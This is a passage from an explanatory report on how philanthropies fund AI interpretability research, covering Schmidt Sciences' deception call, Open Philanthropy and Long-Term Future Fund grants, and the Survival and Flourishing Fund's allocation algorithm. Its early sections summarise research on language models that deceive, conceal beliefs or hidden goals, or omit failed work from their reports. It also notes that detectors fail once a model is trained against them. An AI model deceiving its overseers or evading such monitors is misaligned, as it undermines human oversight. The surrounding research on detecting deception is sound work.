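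The programme was a pilot. Schmidt Sciences said that signs of meaningful progress might unlock "a significantly larger investment", but did not say how much or what would count as progress. The prospect of more funding still gave researchers a reason to work on deception, whether or not they won a first-round grant.

### Three invented proposals

Staff and outside reviewers were to judge proposals on scientific rigour, potential impact, feasibility, team, cost and fit with the research agenda. Schmidt Sciences did not publish how much each criterion counted, but fit alone would have ruled out many good interpretability projects.

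Suppose a group wants to replace the sparsity penalty in an SAE with one that can capture features arranged in a circle, such as the days of the week. It plans to measure how accurately the new SAE reconstructs a model's activations. Schmidt Sciences would reject this proposal as out of scope, although Open Philanthropy's 2025 call invited work on the difficulty SAEs have with such features. The group could become eligible by using the new features to detect lies and comparing the results with a black-box judge. Reviewers would then have to decide whether the project was really about deception or had added the experiment to qualify for the money.

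A second group proposes a lie-detecting probe. The proposal is clearly in scope, so the outcome would depend on the quality of the tests. Al Zami and colleagues examined a dataset in which models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge scored 0.916, without any access to activations. When the researchers compared only replies with identical wording, a standard probe scored 0.779 on one model. This was modestly better than chance, since about one in 40 random directions scored 0.733 or more. The group would also need to test the probe on models trained to hide their beliefs, because researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute found that detectors based on activations did much worse on these.

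The probe might not have to beat the judge by itself. Suppose the judge scores 0.90, the probe scores 0.85, and the judge scores 0.93 when it can see the probe's output. The probe adds useful information even though it scores lower than the judge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier work that values probes by this kind of gain. Schmidt Sciences asked for tools that outperform black-box baselines, and the judge and probe together would meet that requirement.

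The last group wants to reverse engineer the circuit that a language model uses to add two-digit numbers. The project would have fit Olah's 2021 requirements well, but the reviewers would reject it at once because it has no connection to deception. The group might instead study a model that works out the correct sum and then reports a wrong one. Researchers could catch every wrong answer with a calculator, but they might need to study the circuit to tell a lie from a mistake. However, a black-box researcher could also ask for the same sum again without the pressure to lie and see whether the model gets it right. To satisfy the reviewers, the group would need a task in which neither checking the answer nor repeating the question exposes the lie.

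### The awards

Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions by the summer of 2026. On 23 November, the news items on its home page, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*, included 28 new fellows in its AI2050 programme and $10 million for AI research in the humanities, but no interpretability awards. It may have chosen the recipients without announcing them. Until the names are public, outsiders cannot check how strictly the reviewers applied the rules.

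Schmidt Sciences has also funded related work through a broader programme, Science of Trustworthy AI. The programme's 2026 call offered up to $1 million in one tier and between $1 million and $5 million in another. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 from the 2025 round to study motivated reasoning in language models, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon won an award to make models' step-by-step explanations match how they reach their answers, according to Stanford MS&E's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*. Neither announcement mentions examining activations or weights, so it is unclear whether these count as interpretability grants. The awards suggest that Schmidt Sciences' interest in how models reason extends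 beyond its interpretability call.

### Should a call be this narrow?

One argument for concentrating on deception is that good behaviour in other safety tests means little if a model can hide what it would do. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI's deception team argued on these grounds that reliable detection would reduce a broad class of risks, and that white-box methods were the more promising way to detect deception.

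*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for the second claim. Researchers had a small model conceal answers it knew. As the model gave its false answers more confidently, a black-box detector's score fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the score of a detector that read the activations stayed near 0.95. But the black-box detector used only statistics about the model's output probabilities. A judge that knew the right answers might have done much better, so the experiment would not necessarily meet Schmidt Sciences' standard.

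Detectors are also improving quickly. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a probe trained on about 163,000 transcripts reached a median AUROC of 0.94 on models with hidden goals, compared with 0.75 for the best probe from a study a few months earlier. The comparison is rough because the probes differed in design and training data, and the earlier score was averaged over more models. Still, researchers with a shared target can at least compare their results this way. A funder that pays for one kind of result can also tell whether it got it much more easily than a funder that supports twenty research areas.

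The main drawback of Schmidt Sciences' rules is that useful methods often come from work with no application in view. A researcher trying to put SAEs on firmer theoretical foundations, for example, may not know for years whether the result will help detect lies. This would be a serious objection if every funder adopted the same rules. It is weaker while Coefficient Giving and others pay for more basic research, though an academic who relies on Schmidt Sciences may not easily find another funder.

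The baseline rule could also exclude useful methods. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that white-box access has helped less than researchers hoped when the transcript already settles the answer. In AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, black-box tools beat white-box ones. If the transcript settles the answer in most available tests, a method that would help detect a well-hidden lie may look useless. Schmidt Sciences could reduce the problem by paying for harder datasets, as it did through the contest's red teams.

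Finally, applicants may choose to study the lies that are easiest to score. Anthropic pointed out in a study of lie detectors that a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false. For example, an AI agent might spend days on a task and leave the failed experiments out of its report. Schmidt Sciences' definition covers that omission, but an applicant who has to beat a baseline within three years would find it much easier to study a model that gives the wrong capital of Honduras.

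## Grants to university groups, new organizations and individuals

Researchers can also get philanthropic money without answering a call for proposals. In September 2023, between its two calls, Open Philanthropy had no open application for technical AI safety research, but it was still funding people and research groups its staff had found in other ways. One of its grantmakers described this in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), an online discussion with the LTFF's managers. Only one person at Open Philanthropy then worked full-time on technical AI safety grants, and the grantmaker warned readers not to conclude that a project was poor value just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it.

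Because there is no published list of requirements, grantmakers rely heavily on what other researchers say about an applicant. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, recommended a grant to Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas of Harvard. Its staff first reviewed the pair's earlier work, asked other researchers about its quality, and met the pair to discuss how they would spend the money, according to Giving What We Can, a charity that promotes effective giving. If the work goes well, the funder may renew the grant, this time drawing on its own experience with the group.

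### David Bau's group at Northeastern

Open Philanthropy has funded David Bau's group several times. Bau received one of the April 2022 awards under its first call. That November, it recommended $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting large language models. In September 2023 it added a postdoctoral position for Sam Marks, who was to work on mechanistic interpretability. In 2024 it recommended a further $1,095,017 over two years for the same stated purpose as the November 2022 grant, nearly doubling the main grant from about $281,000 to $548,000 a year.

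Two records give different amounts for the postdoctoral grant. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* lists $116,072, but Good Ventures' entry of the same title lists $72,062 and notes that the amount changed in September 2025, without giving a reason for the 38% cut. With the lower figure, the three grants after April 2022 total about $1.73 million.

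Two of the three grant descriptions give only the broad topic of interpreting language models, which presumably left Bau free to choose the questions and methods. None mentions a paper that the grants funded. It is therefore hard to tell whether Open Philanthropy renewed its support because of a particular result, or what Bau's students would have studied without the grants.

Bau also had public money. According to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, the US National Science Foundation gave the university $9 million to launch the National Deep Inference Fabric, with Bau as principal investigator. The service later helped to run the lie-detection contest. The grant is about five times the three Open Philanthropy grants combined, but it pays for shared research infrastructure, so it might not have covered the same students and experiments.

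### Other research groups

On Longview's recommendation, the Longtermism Fund gave Wattenberg and Viégas $110,000, mostly for a computing cluster and for graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to them of $1,000,000 over two years.

The pair look for models of the world inside neural networks, such as a representation of the board in a network that plays Othello. They hoped one day to build a dashboard showing how an AI system represents its user and itself. Open Philanthropy described its grant very similarly, as funding research into whether language models have developed internal models of the user and themselves. Most likely, the researchers already had the idea and the funders liked it. If so, the money affected how much of this research got done, and how soon, more than the subject of the work.

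Open Philanthropy also recommended $737,000 over two years for the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, led by Atticus Geiger. Geiger has helped develop causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a complicated one. Researchers test a simple model of a neural network by changing the network's activations and checking whether the results match the model's predictions. The grant also paid for a mentorship programme and open-source course materials on mechanistic interpretability. These could spread the group's methods to people who never apply for a grant, an effect that can't be measured by counting research projects.

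Some of Open Philanthropy's grants were much smaller. It recommended $70,000 for independent research by Neel Nanda, who now makes grants to others through Manifund. It also supported work led by Alex Tamkin, one of its own AI fellows, through the nonprofit FAR AI. The first grant, of $50,000, funded general interpretability research, and a follow-up of $100,000 funded the design of a more interpretable alternative to the transformer, the architecture behind leading language models. Open Philanthropy had therefore funded at least one attempt at such an alternative before it discouraged most applicants from the topic in its 2025 call.

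Timaeus is a research organization that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, to questions such as how training data shapes a network. It received two grants totalling $1,557,000 from Open Philanthropy for operating expenses. The LTFF added $100,000 in April 2024 so that Timaeus could raise salaries and contractors' rates. Timaeus could choose which research this money supported, as it could with the general support it later received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

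A project grant may give the funder less control than it seems to, because it can free up the organization's other money. Caleb Parikh, an LTFF manager, pointed out that organizations therefore have an incentive to offer funders their most attractive projects. Partly for this reason, Parikh rated a workshop grant to Conjecture, an AI safety company, at about a quarter of the cost-effectiveness it would otherwise have had.

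### How the Long-Term Future Fund chose people

The LTFF usually provided funding at an earlier stage. Asya Bergal, who ran Open Philanthropy's 2021 call with Beckstead, also chaired the LTFF. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal wrote that the fund was one of the first grantmakers to offer small grants to individuals. From March 2022 to March 2023, it received 878 applications and funded 263, with an average grant of $34,600.

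At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager took charge of each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and others could add scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 after that. In the September 2023 discussion, one manager wrote that a single person evaluated the vast majority of applications, with a quick check by the chair. Another said that two or three people usually evaluated each one. The managers would rather fund a project that one of them loved and the rest felt neutral about than one that everybody mildly liked.

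The fund published some of its reasons, which Open Philanthropy rarely did for grants of this kind. In *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explained a $50,000 grant to Joseph Bloom, who was studying decision transformers, models that learn to choose actions. Bloom had already found circuits in one. Thomas Larsen, the manager who assessed the application, thought few people were doing interpretability on models trained by reinforcement learning, and that such work was very relevant to safety. A referee had also ranked Bloom among the top three participants in ARENA, a training course.

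Larsen expected that without the grant, Bloom would try other funders and then look for an engineering job at an AI safety organization. He thought people generally got more done inside an organization and encouraged Bloom to apply for such jobs, but there were few openings. His prediction of what would happen without the grant is a guess, but estimating a grant's effect on the field's agenda requires such a prediction, and funders seldom write one down.

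Several grants went to people whose research direction the managers doubted. Four researchers received $167,480 to extend a method by Burns and colleagues that searches a model's activations for a direction representing whether a statement is true. Larsen expected even a successful project to improve monitoring only slightly, because the detector would fail once developers trained a model against it. The applicants had also been vague about their plans and had no established research record. But they had made a promising start and had strong references, including one from Burns, and Larsen wanted to give them a chance.

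Oliver Habryka approved a $220,000 grant to Alexander Turner for a year's work on the mechanistic interpretability of reinforcement learning and on shard theory, Turner's account of how trained models acquire values. Habryka disagreed quite strongly with the direction of most of Turner's alignment research, but thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years. Turner kept finding more than Habryka had expected in an approach that had looked fruitless, and Habryka especially wanted to reward work that might prove him wrong.

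Schmidt Sciences' reviewers would reject a proposal outside the scope of its call even if the applicant was strong. At the LTFF, a strong record or a good reference could outweigh a manager's doubts about the topic. This probably allowed a wider range of research, but it also favoured applicants whom well-known researchers would vouch for. LTFF managers chose which grants to explain at length, so these cases may not be typical.

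### Stipends and first projects

Most of the LTFF's interpretability grants were stipends for a few months' work. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues listed dozens of them in *May 2023 to March 2024*.

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathaniel Monson | $70,000 | 6 months | Study in order to move into alignment research, with a focus on mechanistic interpretability |
| Danielle Ensign | $60,000 | 6 months | Look for circuits in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer |
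| Bilal Chughtai | $48,084 | 6 months | Learn new skills and investigate superposition in attention heads, supervised by Neel Nanda |
| Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski | $27,892 | 3 months | Extend a fellowship project on extracting a model's internal concepts |
| Matthias Dellago | $25,907 | 6 months | Write a master's thesis on how attention works |
| Keith Wynroe | $22,395 | 5 months | Continue learning mechanistic interpretability after a fellowship |

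These come to between about $4,300 and $11,700 a month. Habryka said he started with what a person could earn in industry and subtracted 30%. He also thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees, because they pay for things like health insurance themselves. The aim was to keep good researchers from leaving for industry without attracting people who only wanted easy money.

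The small grants often connected people with groups that already had larger funders. Chughtai received a second stipend of $42,460 to do research with Bau as a mentor, at a time when Open Philanthropy was partly funding Bau's laboratory. Monte MacDiarmid, who had won an award under the 2021 call, shared a $40,000 LTFF grant with Lisa Thiergart to turn blog posts about steering language models into academic papers. The fund's managers hoped that academic criticism would make the work more rigorous. They also worried that better steering might make AI more profitable and speed up its development, but they made the grant anyway. When the fund reported on the grant, both papers had appeared as preprints, though apparently not yet in a journal or at a conference.

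Logan Smith's stipends show that a recipient could change research topics and keep receiving funding. In January 2022 the LTFF gave Smith $40,000 to build language-model tools for alignment researchers. It went on paying $40,000 every six months for two years, and by October 2023 the stated purpose was research on sparse autoencoders, which Smith's team had used to find interpretable directions in language models. The fund also gave Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the resulting paper, a $35,923 stipend.

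Linchuan Zhang, one of the managers, ranked the work on SAEs by these researchers and by Anthropic among the most meaningful advances in interpretability in 2023. A senior safety researcher who read a draft of the fund's report objected that Anthropic's study was far more valuable, because only Anthropic had enough evidence to justify extending the method. Zhang found this plausible but admitted not having the expertise to settle it.

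The LTFF then made it harder for mechanistic interpretability projects to get grants. Its managers thought other funders and employers had become much more interested in the subject, partly because of results by the fund's own grantees, and they wanted to encourage safety researchers to work on other things. Zhang and colleagues called the change mild to moderate and said the managers remained broadly optimistic about the field. Still, this is an unusually clear case of a funder trying to change the research agenda. The change went against the general trend in funding, so it may have made the field a little more varied.

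The Long-Term Future Fund's interpretability grants varied widely in size. In March 2024 the fund gave an anonymous recipient $275,000, several times its average grant, for a platform for interpretability research on language models. It later published a lightly fictionalized list of borderline applications, including one for $6,000 to replace SAE features with short Python programs. The applicant had a full-time job in industry and would have worked on the project at weekends.

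### Smaller grants from Manifund's regrantors

Grants by Manifund's regrantors average about $15,000, less than half the LTFF's average in 2022–23, and some interpretability grants are much smaller. Ryan Kidd gave $900 for a student to present mechanistic interpretability research at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Nanda gave about $2,000 to the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision models. Grants of this size can determine whether someone attends a conference but are too small to support a research programme.

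Sometimes several regrantors contribute to the same project. In March 2026, Nanda, Kidd and two others gave $10,000 each to Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Manifund lists the project as "Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI", so it is unclear how much of the money was for interpretability.

The regrantors also fill gaps between larger grants. In 2023, Bryce Meyer received $50,000 from the LTFF to improve open-source interpretability software. Two years later, Meyer was raising "bridge funding" for the TransformerLens library, and three regrantors supplied about $18,000 of it. Longterm Wiki's *6-month salary to build & enhance open-source mechanistic interpretability tooling* lists the total bridge funding as $30,000. Researchers elsewhere relied on this software, but Meyer was still seeking funding for only a few months at a time.

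### Two funders for Leap Labs

In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $230,000 to Leap Labs, a new organization, and the LTFF gave it $195,000 as seed funding for one year. Leap Labs' founder, Jessica Rumbelow, wanted to automate interpretability with tools that would work on many kinds of models, whereas the Circuits researchers had analyzed networks piece by piece.

Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins had discovered words that language models handle very oddly, the best known being "SolidGoldMagikarp". Matthew Gray, who assessed the application for the LTFF, was excited mainly by the quality of that research. He liked that other people could easily verify it, and he thought trends in AI called for methods that did not depend on one type of model. Open Philanthropy explained its decision more briefly in *Leap Labs interpretability research*, saying it made the grant primarily because an unnamed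 external technical adviser had recommended it.

The two decisions may not have been fully independent, because the funders had close ties. Bergal worked for Open Philanthropy while chairing the LTFF, and Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. During 2021 and 2022 the LTFF also tried, to some degree, to apply the same standard as Open Philanthropy. However, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who took part in the September 2023 discussion estimated that only around 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy.

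Neither funder's description mentions the other grant, so they may have agreed to split the cost or decided independently to fund the same organization. If one had refused, Rumbelow might have started on a smaller scale with the other's money. Each funder could truthfully say it helped create Leap Labs, but adding up the organizations each helped create would count Leap Labs twice.

Leap Labs was meant to rely on grants only briefly. Rumbelow planned to sell interpretability products to fund further research, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow*. The fund, which had the same grantmaking team as the LTFF, recorded the start-up's launch as the grant's outcome but reported no research results.

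### Quick decisions and short horizons

Independent researchers could get an answer from the LTFF fairly quickly. Half of its applicants heard back within 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. In a September 2023 discussion, a fund manager estimated the average wait at about two months, although the fund's website promised a decision within eight weeks. Another participant, who had raised money for other nonprofits, guessed that two months was still faster than 80% of foundations, though the wait may still be hard for applicants whose stipends have just run out.

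Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Many came from people who had just finished the MATS fellowship and wanted to continue their projects. Meanwhile, funding shrank after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, as its founders had been major donors to similar causes. In mid-2023 the LTFF put on hold about the bottom 40% of the grants its managers considered good enough to fund. Its acceptance rate, counting applications rejected without a full review, fell from 37% in the period ending April 2023 to 19% in the following eleven months.

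The managers calculated that the higher bar they adopted at the end of 2022 would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. A grantee seeking renewal could therefore lose funding even if their research was going as well as before.

Six months is long enough to replicate a result or finish a paper. Starting a project that might show nothing for two years is risky, because the researcher will need evidence of progress for the next application. Smith was able to change subject partway through only because the fund kept renewing a stipend it could have ended every six months.

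University groups have more secure funding, though perhaps less secure than the totals suggest. Bau's two main grants together covered about four years, but he could not have known in November 2022 that he would receive the second. A doctorate in the United States usually takes five years or more, so neither grant alone would have supported a new student through the whole degree.

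## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocates money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets each evaluator direct part of the budget. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers instead averaged their scores, so one manager's strong dislike could get an application rejected. Jaan Tallinn, Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka and two others developed SFF's procedure, the S-Process, according to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. The "S" stands for simulation, because the software shows donors, before they commit any money, which grants would result from their choices.

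### From application to grant

Organizations may apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) at any time, and SFF collects the applications into an annual round. Independent researchers need a charity to receive the money on their behalf. SFF says recipients must, by default, release their software and other intellectual property under open licences. An interpretability group therefore could not normally use a grant to build a proprietary tool.

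The donors agree on four to twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders. In 2026 SFF received about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before. It asked evaluators to skim all of them and form opinions on at least 50, its staff said in a reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical account by one of that year's evaluators.

Evaluators draw a curve of marginal value for each applicant rather than propose a grant size. The curve shows how much good one more dollar would do, given what the applicant has already received. The software does not let the curves rise, since a group's first $100,000 might pay a researcher it badly needs, while its tenth $100,000 might pay for a nicer office. Evaluators read one another's notes, discuss their disagreements in a series of meetings and revise their curves until the last meeting ends.

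The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, which determine how much money each evaluator directs. In a conversation with Austin Chen, *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka stressed that the funder decides last. A funder who had planned to give $2 million can read the evaluators' reasoning, find it weak, and give $200,000 or nothing. The funder can also change individual grants at the end.

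### The allocation rule

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described an algorithm in which the evaluators take turns to spend. Let *x*ᵢ be the money allocated so far to applicant *i*, and let *V*(*e*, *i*, *x*ᵢ) be the value that evaluator *e* places on that applicant's next dollar. Let *y*ₑ be the money that *e* has directed so far, and let *W*(*e*, *y*ₑ) be the value that the funder places on letting *e* direct another dollar. For each small step *s*, the software does the following:

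1. Find the evaluator *e* with the highest *W*(*e*, *y*ₑ).
2. Find the applicant *i* with the highest *V*(*e*, *i*, *x*ᵢ) for that evaluator.
3. Add *s* to both *x*ᵢ and *y*ₑ, and repeat until the budget runs out.

If the funder draws the same falling curve for two evaluators, they take turns allocating money. The total *x*ᵢ includes everyone's money, so once one evaluator has funded a group, the others also get less value from funding it.

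Suppose a funder has $600,000, trusts two evaluators equally and spends in steps of $100,000. (SFF has used steps of $1,000.) Kim is keen on interpretability, and Lee prefers policy work. They value each further $100,000 as follows:

| Evaluator and applicant | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim: interpretability nonprofit | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Kim: evaluations group | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
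| Kim: policy group | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lee: interpretability nonprofit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee: evaluations group | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Lee: policy group | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Kim goes first and picks the interpretability nonprofit (10). Lee picks the policy group (9). Kim's value for the nonprofit has dropped to 8, but this is still higher than 7 for the evaluations group, so Kim picks the nonprofit again. Lee now prefers the evaluations group (8) to giving the policy group more (7). On the last two turns, Kim picks the nonprofit (6) and Lee picks the policy group (7). The nonprofit ends up with $300,000, the policy group with $200,000 and the evaluations group with $100,000.

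Now suppose Kim loses confidence in interpretability and lowers the nonprofit's values to 4, 3, 2 and 1. Kim spends the first two turns on the evaluations group and the last on the nonprofit. Lee no longer needs to support the evaluations group and gives everything to the policy group. The nonprofit's grant falls to $100,000 and the evaluations group gets $200,000. The policy group gets $300,000, which is $100,000 more than before, even though neither evaluator changed their mind about it.

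### Is one enthusiast enough?

SFF says the process generally favours applicants whom at least one evaluator is excited to fund. That is true of the first version of the example, in which Kim's enthusiasm alone wins the nonprofit half the budget. The nonprofit would get the same amount if Lee thought its work was worthless or even harmful, unless Lee talked Kim out of funding it.

But the enthusiast can direct money to an applicant only if the funder assigns them a budget. In that example, the nonprofit would get $400,000 if the funder deferred only to Kim and nothing if the funder deferred only to Lee. The enthusiast must also prefer the applicant to the alternatives. Kim likes the evaluations group too, but gives it no money because other uses of the budget rank higher. Doubling all of Kim's numbers would not change the allocation, because the software compares them only with one another.

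SFF partly offsets this preference for strong individual opinions with a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves. Averaging Kim's and Lee's original numbers would give each applicant $200,000, which would help the evaluations group because both like it but neither likes it best. The simulated evaluator directed $1.69 million in 2024, according to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and $3.58 million in 2025.

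Two grants from 2025 illustrate the difference. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, got $1,014,000. Of that, $1,002,000 came from the three evaluators on one of the round's specialized tracks and $12,000 from the six on the main track. SFF does not publish each evaluator's share, so the $1,002,000 may reflect strong support from only one of the three or from all of them. FAR AI got $919,000, including $676,000 from the simulated evaluator, so its support was probably much broader.

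### Speculation grants

A round takes six to eight months. For organizations that cannot wait, SFF gives 30 to 40 "Speculators" budgets for quick "speculation grants," and most recipients get the money within a month of approval. SFF deducts this grant from whatever the organization later receives in the round. If the speculation grant was larger, the organization keeps it but gets nothing more.

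Speculators also largely decide which applications are evaluated. An application is guaranteed consideration only if it has a speculation grant. Evaluators can add others but rarely do, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a grant. An interpretability researcher therefore usually has to persuade a Speculator before the evaluators will consider the proposal.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025) replenishes Speculators' budgets through a system it calls "impact futures". It settles the adjustments to their budgets in the next round, which gives Speculators a reason to predict what the evaluators will favour. Speculators don't know who the evaluators will be, so their safest guess may be an organization that did well in earlier rounds.

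SFF's administrators can also overrule Speculators, and in 2026 they blocked speculation grants to advocacy organizations. Habryka said that about 25 groups had expected the money, and he guessed that the delayed grants totaled between $3 million and $10 million. The block did not target interpretability, but it shows that administrators can affect the results of the process even if they don't draw any of the curves themselves.

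### Matching pledges

Since 2025, applicants have been able to ask for some of their funding as a matching pledge, a promise to match outside donations up to a limit. Each applicant chooses the matching rate. At a rate of 0.25, the funder adds 25 cents to every outside dollar, and at a rate of 4, it adds four dollars.

Applicants who accept a pledge get an advantage, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets out in some detail. The software first allocates the budget as if there were no pledges. It then calculates a multiplier for each applicant:

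*L* = (expected value of the grant and the outside donations it attracts) ÷ (value of the grant alone)

Applicants without a pledge have *L* = 1. The software multiplies every evaluator's curve for an applicant by that applicant's *L*, then allocates the whole budget again. A lower matching rate brings in more outside money per SFF dollar, so it usually produces a larger *L*.

In the second version of the example, Kim valued the nonprofit's first $100,000 at 4 and its second at 3, and the nonprofit received $100,000. Suppose the nonprofit had offered to take its first $100,000 as a one-to-one pledge and SFF expected it to raise the full matching amount. If only Kim's numbers are used, for simplicity, *L* = (4 + 3) ÷ 4 = 1.75, so Kim's values rise to 7 and 5.25. When the software runs again, all three applicants receive $200,000. The nonprofit's recommendation doubles, though half of it now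 depends on finding other donors, and the policy group's falls by $100,000 because the nonprofit agreed to raise matching funds.

The multiplier may be too generous. SFF will match a donation that someone had promised before the pledge existed, or one from a donor who has never heard of it, so an applicant can get credit for attracting money that was coming anyway. Grants from large foundations also count, but money that comes directly or indirectly from the round's own funders does not. Because Dustin Moskovitz became a funder in 2026, this presumably rules out grants that Coefficient Giving makes with his money, so interpretability groups that rely on those grants would have to find matching donations elsewhere.

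*SFF is very suboptimal* guesses that most of the 2026 evaluators didn't understand the system either, and expects that several left the settings for pledges at their default values. SFF had explained the details only at the very end.

### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

SFF allocated $34.33 million in 2025, far above its own estimate of $10 million to $20 million. According to an outside count of the 89 recommended organizations, about 86% of the money was for AI. About $9.7 million of the total, or 28%, was in matching pledges.

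Most of the overshoot came from the Freedom Track. SFF ran a main track with six evaluators and two specialized tracks, Fairness and Freedom, with three each. It expected each specialized track to direct between $2 million and $4 million. The Freedom Track's evaluators directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the whole main track, while the Fairness Track's directed $1.8 million. Fairness evaluators may have seen fewer projects they wanted to fund, but a gap this large suggests that Tallinn also chose to defer much more to the Freedom Track.

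For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million, including separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. With Moskovitz's money, the main round alone came to $63.13 million. Tallinn's and Moskovitz's shares varied from grant to grant. For technical research by the Agent Foundations Field Network, SFF lists $37,000 and $166,000, apparently from Tallinn and Moskovitz respectively. It lists a $338,000 grant to the AI & Democracy Foundation under Tallinn's name alone.

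### Interpretability recipients

SFF has no separate category for interpretability, so the last column of the table below is only a rough description. The table gives amounts for the second half of 2023 and for 2025. For the 2023 period, SFF also reported money that Tallinn gave through two related programmes.

| Recipient | Late 2023 | 2025 | Interpretability's place in its work |
|---|---|---|---|
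| Timaeus | $455,400 | $276,000 | Most of it |
| FAR AI | $876,577 | $919,000 | One of several research areas |
| PIBBSS | $186,000 | $1,014,000 | Some of the researchers it supports |
| MATS, including its London office | $1,167,300 | $289,000 | One of several subjects that fellows study |
| Apollo Research | $882,500 | None listed | A major area, alongside testing models for deception |
| Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $1,000,000 | None listed | A substantial part |

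Interpretability received 0.8% of the 2025 recommendations if only Timaeus is counted, or 7.3% if everything that went to the four 2025 recipients in the table is included. The higher figure surely overstates interpretability funding at those four organizations, though a few others on the list may do some interpretability work.

Much of the 2025 money was conditional. Timaeus, FAR AI and PIBBSS had already received a total of $290,000 in speculation grants, but the remaining $1.9 million was all matching pledges. FAR AI had chosen a matching rate of $0.25 for each dollar raised, so it needed to raise about $2.9 million by September 2026 to claim its full $719,000. Timaeus needed to raise about $275,000 to claim $206,000. The headline figures therefore include money that the recipients might never have received.

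The grants most clearly for interpretability were much smaller. In 2023 Tallinn also funded Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own evaluators. SFF's list of Lightspeed awards includes seven with "interpretability" in the name, from $1,000 for Hiremath Interpretability Tools to $88,900 for the Nabeshima Interpretability Study. They totalled $412,600, about 4% of the programme's $9.62 million.

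After the 2025 round, SFF simulated larger budgets to advise other donors. If the budget had been $5 million larger, Timaeus would have received $100,000 more, and if it had been $15 million larger, Timaeus would have received $450,000 more, according to SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The $450,000 is 3% of the extra $15 million, almost four times Timaeus's share of the actual round. The evaluators apparently thought Timaeus could use far more than it got, but wanted to fund other organizations first.

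### One donor and several evaluators

The S-Process probably produces more varied grants than a committee that had to agree unanimously. PIBBSS would have received very little if the main track's evaluators had decided, and a group with an unusual approach, such as Timaeus, needs to convince only a few people. Habryka has also argued that a foundation's employees share a reputation and so tend to appear united in front of their donor, whereas S-Process evaluators criticize one another's reasoning in front of the funder.

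*Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, a companion post to *SFF is very suboptimal*, expresses less certainty about this. Evaluators know they are competing for the funder's money, so they have an incentive to make recommendations the funder will like. Between three and six of the evaluators in a typical round have served before. An evaluator who disagreed with Tallinn about the value of interpretability could say so, but might direct less money as a result and might not be asked back.

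Tallinn does not always follow the evaluators' recommendations. In 2023 the S-Process evaluators recommended $223,000 for Tegmark's group, but Tallinn had already given it $1 million. This may have been the largest grant to interpretability researchers in that round, and the evaluators' opinion did not affect its size.

Evaluators also need to know something about a project to disagree about it. The 2026 critic, who probably read none of the applications in full, found that colleagues often relied on AI summaries. The critic also recalled an experienced evaluator whose curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The evaluator changed some of the curves after the critic objected. Someone who appears to have been that evaluator replied that the limit had made more sense in context, but endorsed the criticism overall. With so little time for each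 proposal, evaluators are likely to depend on an organization's reputation, especially if its research is as technical as Timaeus's.

SFF's funding varies mainly in which organizations receive it. An evaluator who thinks sparse autoencoders are a dead end can rank a group that uses them lower, but general support lets the group keep using them. SFF therefore has less direct influence over research methods than Schmidt Sciences.

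A second funder probably adds more variety than another evaluator would, because Moskovitz can back people whom Tallinn trusts less. Habryka has since started another S-Process, Lightcone Commons, which plans four rounds a year and a shorter application. According to Manifund, its initial money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the LTFF and others. An interpretability group that both men have declined to fund may therefore find few new donors there.

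## Computing power, model access and shared tools

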